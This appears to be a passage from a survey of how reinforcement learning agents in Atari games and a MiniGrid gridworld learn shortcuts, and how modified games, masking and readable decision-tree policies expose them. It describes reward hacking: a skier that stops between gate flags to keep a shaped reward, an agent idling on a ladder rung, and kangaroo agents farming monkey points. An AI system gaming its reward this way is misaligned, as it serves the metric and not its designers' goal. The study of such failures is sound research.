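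The scores against the frozen opponent are not enough to rule out the objection about unfamiliar input. Each frame looks ordinary, but a pixel agent sees four frames together, and in training it rarely saw the opponent stand still while the ball flew away at an angle. Its network could be reacting badly to this combination. That seems less likely than with a missing paddle, and it is hard to see why it would affect five different algorithms so similarly.

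### Why the importance maps were misleading

Before the test with the hidden opponent, the pixel agents had seemed to be playing for the right reasons. Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for DQN agents with two different kinds of network unit, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer could suppose that the agent looked at the ball to reach it, at its own paddle to steer it, and at the opponent to aim.

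The trouble is that very different rules can produce the same map. Take two simple policies:

- Move level with the ball, and check the opponent's position to decide where to aim.
- Move level with the opponent, and check the ball's horizontal position to decide when to get ready.

Both policies need the ball and both paddles, so a perfectly accurate map would highlight all three objects for either one. For the second policy, the map would leave out the important fact that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. A tree contains the comparison itself, with the names of the two objects and the threshold.

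More detailed measurements of importance have the same limitation. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, built their own version of Pong and trained 50 agents on it. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. For 150 frames, they identified the neurons in the last hidden layer that accounted for 90% of the relevance and recorded which objects each neuron responded to.

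The ball came out as the most relevant object. Some neurons responded to the ball alone, some to the ball with the agent's paddle, and some to the ball with the opponent's paddle. These responses do not settle whether the agents tracked the ball, because a neuron that combines the ball with the opponent's paddle could serve either of the two policies above. Beylier and colleagues did not hide or freeze the opponent to test which one it served.

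They did find that relevance can predict behaviour when a test forces the agent to choose. In another version of the game, they added a second ball worth no points. They then sent both balls towards the agent along 100 pairs of paths, timed to arrive together but too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The more relevance an agent's network gave to one ball compared with the other, the more the agent tended to go for it. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it. A relevance map can help show which of two objects an agent prefers, but the question in ordinary Pong is what the agent uses the opponent's paddle for.

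### What the pixel agents were following

Delfosse and colleagues could read the SCoBot's decision tree, but they had no comparable rule for the pixel agents and had to infer the shortcut from how those agents played. The pixel agents learned the same game with the same cue available, and they failed when the experimenters removed that cue or made it useless. The most natural explanation is that they had learned the same shortcut, though the two kinds of agent could have failed for different reasons. When the opponent disappeared, for instance, the SCoBot might have failed because its input list contained a meaningless number, and a pixel agent because the image was unfamiliar.

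The score does not distinguish well between these explanations, because it shows that the agent missed the ball but not where it put its paddle. A more precise test would let the opponent move as usual but display its paddle 20 pixels higher than its real position. An agent that tracks the ball would still return it. An agent that copies the opponent would place its paddle about 20 pixels too high and miss, because the paddle is only 16 pixels tall. If the unfamiliar picture confused the network, the agent would also miss, but its errors would not be expected to match the size and direction of the shift. Repeating the test with shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels would also show how much weight the agent gives to each cue, which matters for a policy that uses both, like the SCoBot's tree.

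## Modified Atari games as a test of what agents rely on

The frozen opponent in Pong comes from *HackAtari*, in which Delfosse and colleagues present 50 modified versions of 16 Atari games. Researchers can test any agent on these games, including one whose policy nobody can read, so they have used them to look for shortcuts in games other than Pong. A drop in score is easy to measure, but concluding that the agent relied on a wrong cue takes further argument.

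### Changing a game through its memory

HackAtari changes the emulator's memory while an Atari game is running, because without the game's source code it could not edit the instructions that move the opponent. OCAtari had already identified which bytes hold the positions, colours and speeds of many objects. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns the cars black. Another block of bytes controls how the cars move, and setting them all to the same value makes the cars drive side by side.

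Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 21 moves the paddle, but changing byte 50 has no effect because the game overwrites the new value at the next step without using it.

To freeze the opponent at the right times, HackAtari also needs the direction of the ball, which it gets by comparing the ball's horizontal position with the position one step earlier. In outline, it does this at every step:

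```
if ball.x > previous_ball.x:      # flying towards the agent
    memory[21] = saved_height
else:
    saved_height = memory[21]
```

While the ball flies towards the opponent, the second branch keeps recording the height of the opponent's paddle, so the last recorded height is where the paddle was when it hit the ball. The first branch then writes this height back into memory at every step until the agent returns the ball. The game still calculates the opponent's moves during this time, but HackAtari undoes them.

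Some modifications apply only when a game starts, such as a different maze or starting position, and others replace the reward. The variants differ a good deal in what they change:

- In Freeway, all the cars stand still at the edge of the screen, so the chicken only has to walk straight up.
- In Space Invaders, the shields between the player's cannon and the invaders are one or three pixels further to the right.
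- In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes, the floes stay in place.
- In River Raid, the river under the player's jet becomes a single straight channel of constant width.
- In Boxing, the player's boxer is red and the opponent is blue, and the rules are unchanged.

### Why an easier game makes a better test

A drop in score on a harder game is difficult to interpret. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents fell from 91 points to 2 in Boxing when their boxer could punch with only one arm. But people also did worse, falling from about 1 point to −13, so the agents may have lacked the skill to fight one-armed. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrate on simplifications, which are modified games that people find no harder than the original. If an agent can cross a busy road but not an empty one, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failure.

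The argument can be written as a chain of inequalities. Let *J* be a policy's average score in the original game and *J*′ its average score in the modified one. Let *π* be the agent's policy and *π*\* a policy that follows the intended cue. Suppose the agent plays the original about as well as *π*\*, the modified game is no harder for *π*\*, and the agent's score drops sharply. Then

*J*′(*π*) ≪ *J*(*π*) ≈ *J*(*π*\*) ≤ *J*′(*π*\*).

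The agent now scores far below a policy that follows the intended cue, so it must be following some other rule, but that rule may not be a shortcut.

In Freeway, an agent might learn to step into a lane just after a car has gone past. This rule is sensible on a busy road, and it uses the positions of the cars, as a designer would want. If the cars stop, none goes past, so the chicken waits at the kerb until time runs out. The rule is narrower than the one a person would use, but it doesn't rely on a misleading cue like the opponent's paddle.

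An agent's score can also fall in a modified game without any cue having misled it. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs to the top of a building site and earns points for jumping over barrels along the way. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the barrels, people's average score rose from 7,320 to 50,000, while that of PPO agents fell from 3,480 to 0. PPO agents trained from the start without barrels also scored 0. Neither group of agents had learned to reach the top, so without barrels there was no reward they knew how to earn. The same thing happened in Kangaroo when the experimenters removed the monkeys and falling coconuts.

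Retraining is therefore a valuable control. In the other seven variants that Delfosse and colleagues compared, PPO agents trained on the modified game came within 10% of PPO's score in the original, or beat it. Since the same algorithm could learn to play these variants well, the drop in score for agents trained on the original must come from what they learned there.

A good score on a simplified game is weaker evidence about what an agent relies on than a bad score, because each variant breaks only certain correlations. An agent that depends on a different correlation will still score well.

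### Seventeen games and a comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues applied the argument to 17 games. They report 30 variants in one place and 32 in another. The agents included the six kinds of pixel agent already compared on Pong, several agents that receive only the objects as input, and SCoBots.

People played the original and modified versions of 15 of the games. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of participants, giving 128 in its set-up section and appendix but 134 in its results. The appendix also says that 160 people completed the study. Blüml and colleagues posted this version on 27 May 2025, and its public record lists no later version that resolves the discrepancy. If each person played one game, both 128 and 134 participants would mean between eight and nine players per game, so the difference hardly affects the conclusions.

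To combine games with very different scoring, the researchers used human-normalized scores (HNS), with random play at 0 and the human reference at 1. On their conference poster, Blüml and colleagues show how far each kind of agent fell on this scale between the original and modified games:

| Agent | What the policy receives | Fall in HNS |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | pixels | 1.4 |
| C51 | pixels | 1.4 |
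| DQN | pixels | 1.3 |
| PPO | pixels | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | pixels | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | pixels | 0.5 |
| Binary masks | white boxes in place of objects | 0.7 |
| Planes | one image per kind of object | 0.6 |
| Object-centric network | list of objects | 0.6 |
| SCoBots | named relations between objects | 0.2 |

A drop of 1 equals the full gap between human and random play. People, by contrast, generally kept or improved their scores. IMPALA dropped the least among the pixel agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

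The SCoBots' performance dropped the least. The paper reports an overall loss of about 20%, which appears to be the 0.2 in the table. If so, the loss is a fifth of the distance between random and human play, not necessarily a fifth of the SCoBots' own score. An agent that starts with a lower score also has less room to drop on this scale, so the gap between the SCoBots and the pixel agents may partly reflect how well each played the original games.

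The SCoBots lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. They lost 30% or more on the other six, even though their policies use only named quantities. Training can still lead a policy to rely on the wrong quantity, as it did in Pong, and a readable policy makes this fault easier to find but does not prevent it.

The poster also divides the variants into strict simplifications and changes that leave the difficulty the same. For the second group, even a small hidden increase in difficulty would weaken the argument, and human scores are not precise enough to rule one out. In the earlier *HackAtari* test, people crossed the road about 22 times in normal Freeway and 29 times when all the cars had the same colour, although colour does not affect crossing. With as few as three players per game, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to practice, if people played the modified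 version second, and practice could hide a small increase in difficulty in other variants.

### Hiding everything except the objects

If pixel agents pick up misleading details from the screen, one remedy is to remove those details before the agent sees them. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* with OCCAM, a method that finds the objects in each frame and blanks out the rest. The network and the training algorithm stay the same.

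They compared several kinds of mask. Object masks keep each object's appearance, and binary masks replace each object with a white rectangle. Class masks give the rectangle a colour that depends on the kind of object. Planes put each kind of object in a separate black-and-white image. Another group of agents received no image at all, only OCAtari's list of object properties from the last two frames. The researchers trained every agent with PPO on 40 million frames of the original games, using three seeds, and then tested it without further training. These are some of the results, with the original score first and the modified score second:

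| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
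| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Pong, frozen opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |

Changing the colours ruined the performance of pixel agents in Boxing and River Raid but barely affected agents that used binary masks or planes. The design almost guarantees this robustness, since binary masks and planes don't pass the objects' colours to the network. Object masks do preserve colour, and agents that used them lost about a third of their score when the cars were black.

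Masks gave much less protection when the objects behaved differently. With the cars stopped, agents given object masks, binary masks or an object list got no chickens across. Their inputs showed exactly where every car was, so poor perception cannot explain the failure.

In River Raid, masking made matters worse because it removed the river, which OCCAM treats as background. Without this intended cue, the agents had to memorize the course. Blüml and colleagues point out that an agent can learn the river by playing the game, and the masked agents still flew the original course as well as agents that could see the banks. On a straight river, this knowledge was useless, and the masked agents lost about two thirds of their score.

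The masks' main success was in Pong, where they helped a great deal against the frozen opponent, while agents with the object list lost every point. Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to the convolutional network, which first processes small patches of the image. A ball about to hit the paddle is in the same patch as the paddle, while the opponent is on the other side of the screen. In a list, no object is closer to the paddle than any other. This may explain why the masks beat the list, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the pixel agents had the same kind of network and failed.

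A second test makes the Pong result more puzzling. When the opponent was invisible, agents with every kind of mask won 21–0, so they evidently did not need to see the opponent's paddle. But agents with binary masks or planes still lost many points when the paddle was visible and frozen. Perhaps they had learned to use both the ball and the opponent, so that the ball was enough when the opponent was invisible, but a frozen paddle misled them. If so, making a cue misleading can reveal that an agent relies on it even when hiding the cue does not.

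The average also hides differences between training runs. For binary masks, the 95% confidence interval against the frozen opponent runs from −2 to 20. With only three seeds, the most likely reason for such a wide interval is that some agents learned to rely on the opponent and others did not.

### How the test settings affect the drop

Atari researchers often use sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous move 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. Blüml and colleagues trained their agents with this setting but switched it off for their main tests, so that random repeats would not obscure the effect of each modification. They also published results with it on, some of which look quite different.

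Sticky actions changed how much C51 agents appeared to rely on the shortcut. Against the frozen opponent, their score fell from 11 to 1 with sticky actions, but only from 21 to 18 without them. On the road with stopped cars, agents with planes made 22 crossings with sticky actions and 8 without them, possibly because randomly repeating a move can free an agent stuck in a loop.

With sticky actions, M-DQN improved from 33 crossings to 40 when the cars stopped, and C51 improved from 33 to about 39. Some pixel agents can therefore cope with an empty road, so whether reinforcement learning agents fail on it depends on the agent and the settings.

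Percentage losses need similar care. In Frostbite, PPO agents that played from pixels fell from 47 points to 10 when the ice stopped moving, a loss of 79%. But random moves might earn at least 47 points (in *HackAtari*, they earned 59 on static ice). These agents could not play Frostbite to begin with, so the simplification argument does not apply to them. DQN agents fell from 2,409 points to 41, which is much stronger evidence.

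### Unfamiliar pictures and human knowledge

Unfamiliar input was already a concern in Pong, and the Boxing result shows how serious the problem can be. The pixel agents lost nearly a hundred points because two boxers changed colour, but this drop is not evidence about the agents' tactics. Dependence on colour can also be called a shortcut, but it is a different fault from watching the wrong object.

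This objection applies less to variants that change only behaviour. Agents that received a list of objects instead of a picture still lost 21–0 to a frozen paddle, even though its height was ordinary at every moment. However, the combination of a moving ball and a motionless opponent was unusual, so a matched control would help. The experimenter could recolour the opponent's paddle and leave its movements alone, which changes the picture but keeps the link between paddle and ball. An agent that coped with the new colour but failed against the frozen opponent would probably be relying on the opponent's movements.

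Comparing agents with people is also difficult because people already know a good deal about balls and roads before they play. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether a deep reinforcement learning agent uses visual information the way people do, and their results suggest that it does not. People can also change their strategy mid-game, while the agent's weights stay fixed during the test. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, the sample instructions for players also name the modification, which is information the agent does not get.

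These advantages matter less here than they would in a claim that people learn better than agents from the same experience, because the simplification argument requires only that the modified game be no harder for a policy that follows the intended cue. Retraining agents is one way to check this without people. Delfosse and colleagues found that C51 agents could not learn Freeway when they had to choose a move for every frame, but could if they trained for 7 million steps with stopped cars and then for 3 million with moving ones. The stopped cars made the game easier for a learner with no knowledge of roads.

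The other way is to write the intended rule as a program and run it in both versions of the game. In Pong, a program that keeps the paddle level with the ball doesn't use the opponent's position, so freezing the opponent cannot change how it responds to an approaching ball. A policy that can no longer return the ball once the opponent is frozen must be following a different rule. This check is harder in a game like Ms. Pac-Man, where nobody can write the intended policy in a few lines.

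### The choice of variants

Experimenters choose which variants to build and report, and they may prefer the ones on which agents fail. If they do, the average drop in performance across those variants overstates how fragile agents are in general. The average also does not measure how common shortcuts are. This selection does not affect the narrower claim that a particular agent has a fault, because a single well-controlled failure is enough to show it.

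Many modifications in the published results caused little trouble. In the OCCAM experiments, PPO agents in Bank Heist scored 1,177 with the usual order of cities and 1,165 with a random one. In Space Invaders, they scored 543 with the shields in their usual place and 706 with the shields one pixel to the right. But M-DQN agents, tested with sticky actions, lost 29% of their score when the shields were shifted by one pixel and 62% when they were shifted by three. The network's input image is about half as wide as the screen, so the one-pixel shift is about half a pixel in that image. A loss that grows with the shift suggests that these agents had learned to fire from exact positions.

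Testing a whole family of variants reduces the room for selecting among them. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five block colours in Breakout, with 30 games for each. These results show how often an agent fails within the family, but they cover only colour changes.

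Developers can also overfit to the variants. An agent trained to beat the frozen opponent might still fail against one that moves differently. Developers run the same risk if they use the variants only to choose among finished agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes testing ten agents per algorithm for robustness in Breakout every million training steps. These repeated tests are useful for research, but a developer who kept the version with the best robustness score would need new variants to test it independently.

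More recently, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 original Atari games, with five seeds each, and tested them on the HackAtari variants only afterwards. However, the variants have been public since 2024, so researchers can still design their methods with them in mind.

It would be safer to write new variants after training. JAXtari makes this more practical, because Delfosse and colleagues rewrote the games in ordinary code that a tester can edit without searching for the right byte. The tester still has to guess which correlation to break. In Pong, the decision tree had already pointed to the opponent's paddle. Without a readable policy, a tester might try many colours, speeds and starting positions before thinking of an opponent that stands still.

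## Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing: rewards that point away from the game's goal

In Kangaroo, the agent's odd behaviour is visible in the original game, whereas a Pong agent looks competent until someone modifies the game. According to the game's documentation, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, whom monkeys are holding captive on the top floor. Trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns points.

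Delfosse and colleagues call this an ill-defined reward, another name for reward misspecification. The agents ignore the joey in the same game they trained on, and the game rewards them for what they do instead, so this is not goal misgeneralization. Agents in Seaquest and Skiing also neglect the stated aim, although the reward does not contribute equally in all three games.

### Kangaroo: paying for the climb

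In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys led to scores 4.5 times as high as pursuing the goal in the manual. One remedy is reward shaping, which adds an extra reward to the game's own. With a SCoBot, a person can build this extra reward from the named relations that the agent already uses:

*R*ᵉˣᵖ(Γ) = Σ *α*ᵍ · *g*, summed over the relations *g* in Γ

The person chooses the coefficient *α*ᵍ for each relation. A positive coefficient rewards a larger value and a negative one penalises it. In Pong, penalising the vertical distance between paddle and ball led beginning agents to hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with about every 2,200 without the penalty.

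For Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded progress along the route to the joey. Leaving out the checks for a new episode or a lost life, their code amounts to this:

```
if floor % 2 == 0:         # floor 0 is the top, 3 the bottom
    reward = -player.dx    # pay for moving left
else:
    reward = player.dx     # pay for moving right
reward -= player.dy / 5    # pay for moving up
```

Here `dx` and `dy` are the changes in the player's position since the last step. The route zigzags, so the kangaroo sometimes has to walk away from the joey to reach the next ladder. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the joey would penalise her for this. The kangaroo also loses the reward she has gained if she walks back the way she came. Walking 30 pixels right along the bottom floor adds 30 and walking back subtracts 30, so she gains nothing by pacing.

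Emunds and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write rewards for separate Kangaroo skills, and its similar reward for climbing lacks this property. It gives 0.1 for every step on which the player moves up and 0 for moving down, so an agent could keep collecting reward by climbing up and down the same ladder. The harm may be limited, because a higher-level policy chooses when to use each skill.

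The guided SCoBots, which received the extra reward, completed the level. The pixel agents did not, and the unguided SCoBots did so more often than the pixel agents but far less often than the guided ones. These are the average game scores, again from three training seeds:

| Game | Random play | Pixel agents | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
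| Seaquest | 68 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

As part of the guidance, the researchers also removed concepts they considered unimportant. In Seaquest, where this was apparently the only guidance, the score more than doubled. The extra reward may therefore account for only part of the improvement in Kangaroo.

The Kangaroo scores also complicate the diagnosis. The guided SCoBots climbed to the joey and scored more than the unguided ones, which suggests that punching monkeys wasn't the highest-scoring strategy. The unguided agents may have kept collecting easy points near the start and never found a better strategy. However, pixel agents trained with older emulator settings averaged 13,297 points. Delfosse and colleagues write that pixel agents score highly without completing levels, which fits these agents but not the ones that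 averaged 790. If the high scorers did stay with the monkeys, a skilled agent can score very highly by punching them.

The joey is also hard to find. In the version without monkeys and coconuts, agents could no longer score by punching instead of climbing, yet PPO agents trained there still scored 0. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents learned to reach the joey, with the game's reward unchanged, when the kangaroo also started each game on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey.

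### Seaquest: one line that sends the submarine up

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The manual tells players to retrieve as many divers as they can, but the game gives no points for saving individual divers. Kohler and colleagues found that neither their neural network nor the program distilled from it brought collected divers to the surface.

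The program is short enough to check for a rule about rescue. It contains 14 comparisons, 12 of which involve a shark. The only two that involve a diver compare the diver's height with a shark's. None uses the number of divers on board or the amount of oxygen left. Of the 13 moves at the ends of the branches, 11 include firing a torpedo.

To correct this behaviour, Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

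```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The paper does not define `diver_0`, but it presumably stands for a diver already on board, with a position of 0 when there is none. If it meant a diver still in the water, the submarine would head up as soon as one appeared and would rarely collect anyone. The program returns the first action it reaches, so the new rule overrides all the others. Once a diver is on board, the submarine goes up, even if a shark is in the way. After it delivers the diver, the condition should become false, and the old rules apply again.

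The share of episodes in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This measure is generous because it counts one rescue in an episode the same as ten, although the goal in the manual is to rescue as many divers as possible. The rule also makes the submarine surface with a single diver, and according to the game's description, the player loses a diver by surfacing with fewer than six.

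Surfacing with six divers does earn points in Seaquest. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all the enemies, rescuing six divers became the only way to score, and PPO agents failed to learn the game. When they kept the enemies but made the oxygen unlimited, agents learned to surface once they had collected enough divers. The original reward can therefore lead to rescues if the agent has time to discover that they earn points. Even the guided SCoBots scored only about an eighth of the human reference, so these agents were far from maximizing the game's reward.

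Changing the reward is an alternative to editing the policy. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 a description of Seaquest and its objects and asked it to write a reward function. The function gave 0.1 for touching a diver and 0.05 for hitting an enemy, with penalties for collisions and low oxygen. PPO agents could learn from it, but it rewards the submarine for picking up a diver and not for bringing the diver to the surface. An agent could collect this reward repeatedly without completing a rescue, though the oxygen penalty gives it some reason to surface.

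### Skiing: a late reward and a faulty repair

In Skiing, the player has to pass through gates, each marked by a pair of flags, and finish as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. At every step, the agent receives a reward of between −3 and −7 for the time that has passed, but it receives the reward for the gates only at the end of the run.

The agent therefore has to work out which of its many earlier moves led to the final reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Discounting makes this harder. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5% of its value. The pixel agents and unguided SCoBots both did worse than random play. Their averages and standard deviations were identical in the published results, which could happen if both kinds of agent had learned to repeat one move.

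Delfosse and colleagues added an immediate reward for progress towards the two flags of the next gate:

*R*₁ = Σ [*D*(player, flag)ₜ − *D*(player, flag)ₜ₋₁], summed over both flags

*D* is distance and *t* is the current step. Taken literally, the formula rewards the skier for moving away from the flags. The appendix instead uses the sum of the two horizontal distances, which has the same problem. The intended reward presumably has the opposite sign or uses signed distances.

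With this extra reward, the agent learned to stop between the flags. A made-up example with horizontal distances suggests why. Suppose the flags are at positions 60 and 90. A skier at 50 is 10 pixels from one flag and 40 from the other, for a total of 50. Anywhere between the flags, the total is at its minimum of 30. If the next gate has flags at 100 and 130, a skier who passes the first gate at position 75 then has a total of 25 + 55 = 80. A reward that favours a small total falls when this happens, and the skier can avoid that by stopping at the first gate.

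The time penalty should discourage stopping, but an agent that keeps skiing also incurs it until it reaches the finish. The finish may be so far away that discounting leaves little benefit from getting there.

Delfosse and colleagues then added a second term, the skier's speed down the slope:

*R*₂ = *V*(player)ᵧ

The agent trained with the game's reward plus *R*₁ and *R*₂ no longer stopped, and it averaged −6,530. That score is about 83% of the way from random play to the human reference, though the paper describes it as reaching human scores.

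A reward for passing the gate would avoid the problem more directly. *HackAtari* includes a function that reads the number of remaining gates from memory and gives a reward of 100 whenever that number changes. A skier who stops between two flags gets no further reward from it.

Agents in other games have also stayed where an extra reward was highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents used learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and the learned function gave reward for positions from which success seemed likely. Reaching the key would have ended the level and the reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

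### Bad rewards and slow learners

One way to distinguish a bad reward from a learning problem is to ask what a much better learner would do with the same reward. In Skiing, it would pass through the gates, because the game's own reward agrees with the stated aim. The original failure was therefore a learning problem, not misspecification or goal misgeneralization. *R*₁ introduced misspecification, because a better learner trained on it would only have found the stopping place sooner.

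In Seaquest, a better learner would probably collect six divers at a time and shoot everything it could along the way. The game's reward differs from the aim in the manual, but the agents also neglected the divers because a full rescue is hard. Kangaroo is harder to classify, because nobody has shown whether the highest score comes from rescuing joeys, punching monkeys or doing both. Goal misgeneralization is the wrong label for either game, because the agents had no successful habit of rescuing anyone that could have diverged from the reward in a new situation.

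### What reading the policy added

Anyone who watches the Kangaroo agent for a minute can see that it stays on the bottom floor. Kohler and colleagues ranked the features in their Kangaroo and Seaquest programs by importance and found that neither the joey nor the divers were near the top. They then watched the agents play and saw them fighting monkeys and sharks. The ranking and the play pointed to the same behaviour, but the play was easier to understand.

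In Seaquest, the original agent saved a diver in almost one episode in five. No rule in its program depends on a diver being on board, so these rescues were side effects of moves the submarine made for other reasons. Reading the program was more useful in this game, because a viewer who saw a few rescues could think that the agent was trying to save divers and often failing.

The repair did not require a readable policy. The added line runs before the rest of the program and would work as well in front of a neural network, if something supplied the object list. The programmer needed to know that the submarine wasn't surfacing with its divers, which was visible on the screen, but didn't need to know what made it shoot.

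Reading just one of the skier's decisions could even have reassured a reader. Delfosse and colleagues show a guided SCoBot that turns right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally, and they conclude that it is acting for the right reason. An agent that later stops at the gate could make the same turn for the same reason. To predict the stop from the tree, a reader would have to follow the skier's decisions all the way into the gate, and watching one run is much quicker.

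Even a readable policy doesn't state the game's goal. A reader of the Seaquest program can see that it deals mostly with sharks, but has to know what the designers wanted before calling that a fault. When the reward may be at fault, it is usually better to read the reward function first. For instance, the few lines that reward a kangaroo for climbing show how an agent could exploit them before anyone has trained one.

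## A gridworld agent that follows the wall instead of seeking the goal

An agent can also neglect its goal when the reward is correct. DistShift, a small puzzle in the MiniGrid collection of grid-based games, gives reward only for reaching a green goal square. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* used its tree-training method, SYMPOL, to train an agent that reached the square consistently. The agent's decision tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal.

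According to Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift*, the game's documentation page, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a room and has to reach the top-right corner without stepping into lava on the way. At each step it can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. The episode ends when it reaches the goal, falls into lava or runs out of time. Failure earns 0, and success earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit).

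The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training. The developers also reduced the agent's view from MiniGrid's usual 7 by 7 cells to 3 by 3 so they could draw the tree clearly. The agent stands in the middle of the bottom row of this view, so it sees only the cells on either side of it and the two rows ahead. It can see a wall from the start, but it can't see the goal until it is almost there.

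### Training a tree by gradient descent

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. Gradient descent does not work directly on a decision tree, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero.

SYMPOL gets around this by storing the tree as three sets of numbers. A tree of depth *d* has 2ᵈ − 1 tests and 2ᵈ leaves, so the developers' depth of 7 gives 127 tests and 128 leaves.

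- Each leaf has a preference for each action.
- Each test has a score for every feature, and it uses the feature with the highest score.
- Each test also has a threshold for every feature, but only the threshold for the chosen feature matters.

The policy is then a sum over the leaves *l*:

*π*(*s*) = Σ *a*ₗ · *L*(*s*, *l*)

Here *a*ₗ contains the action preferences of leaf *l*, and *L* is 1 for the leaf that state *s* reaches and 0 for all the others. To calculate *L*, SYMPOL multiplies the results of the tests along the path to the leaf, using *S* where the path follows the "true" branch and 1 − *S* where it follows the "false" one. If a test uses feature *i* with threshold *τ*ᵢ, its result is

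*S* = round(σ(*s*ᵢ − *τ*ᵢ)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a feature is 1 when there is lava ahead and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.4. With lava ahead, σ(1 − 0.4) is about 0.65, which rounds to 1, so the test succeeds. If the threshold rises to 0.41, the result is still 1. The true gradient is therefore zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the threshold during training.

SYMPOL uses a straight-through operator, which rounds when the tree chooses an action but ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient. In the example, it uses the slope of σ, about 0.23, as if raising the threshold had slightly weakened the result. Many updates of this kind can move the threshold past the feature's value and reverse the decision. SYMPOL treats the choice of the highest-scoring feature in the same way.

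PPO supplies the objective, which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. It estimates the advantage using the value function *V*, which SYMPOL represents with a separate neural network. This network doesn't need to be interpretable, because it only helps to train the tree and plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. The separate network makes a large difference to training. When the developers used the same architecture for the policy and the value function, the average return in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, fell from the maximum of 500 to 136.

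Changing a test near the top of the tree can send many states down different branches, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. Another limitation, described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), is that the gradient can at best indicate whether a test's current feature is suitable, not which feature would be better. Finding a good feature often takes trial and error.

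Readers benefit because the tree uses hard yes-or-no tests throughout training. Some earlier methods trained soft trees, which combine several features in each test and follow all branches at once with different weights, and then converted them into ordinary trees. SYMPOL needs no such conversion, only the pruning of tests whose results are already certain, which leaves every decision unchanged.

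### What the tree tests

Each test in the DistShift tree checks whether a particular object is in a particular cell of the 3 by 3 view. The agent takes the left branch if the object is there and the right branch if not. The developers read the tree as essentially keeping an empty cell on the agent's left and stopping the agent from stepping into lava, with no rule for getting around lava.

If an agent is walking beside a wall and the cell to its left is empty, the wall is on its right. Keeping the wall on its right takes the agent from the top-left corner down the left side of the room, along the bottom and up the right side into the goal. The agent never has to recognise the goal, because it only needs to keep moving forward. A test for the goal would not have changed its moves, so training did not favour learning one.

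The scores support this reading. In 25 test episodes, five for each of five training runs, SYMPOL's trees had an average score of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for ordinary neural networks. If every episode ended at the goal, the trees lost 0.061 to the time penalty and the networks lost 0.049, so the trees took about a quarter more steps.

The exact score also fits wall-following. MiniGrid's default version of the room has 7 by 5 free cells and a limit of 252 steps, and the agent starts facing right. Going around the edge takes 14 moves and 3 turns, which earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/252, or 0.939. The developers show only one tree, but this match suggests that most or all of the five had learned to follow the wall. A 13-step route would have earned only about 0.014 more.

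### Moving the goal and the lava

To test their interpretation, the developers put the goal and the lava in random positions and ran the same tree without further training. They illustrate two failures. In one, the agent follows the wall until it gets stuck at the lava. In the other, it walks past the goal, which is directly on its left, and then gets stuck at the lava.

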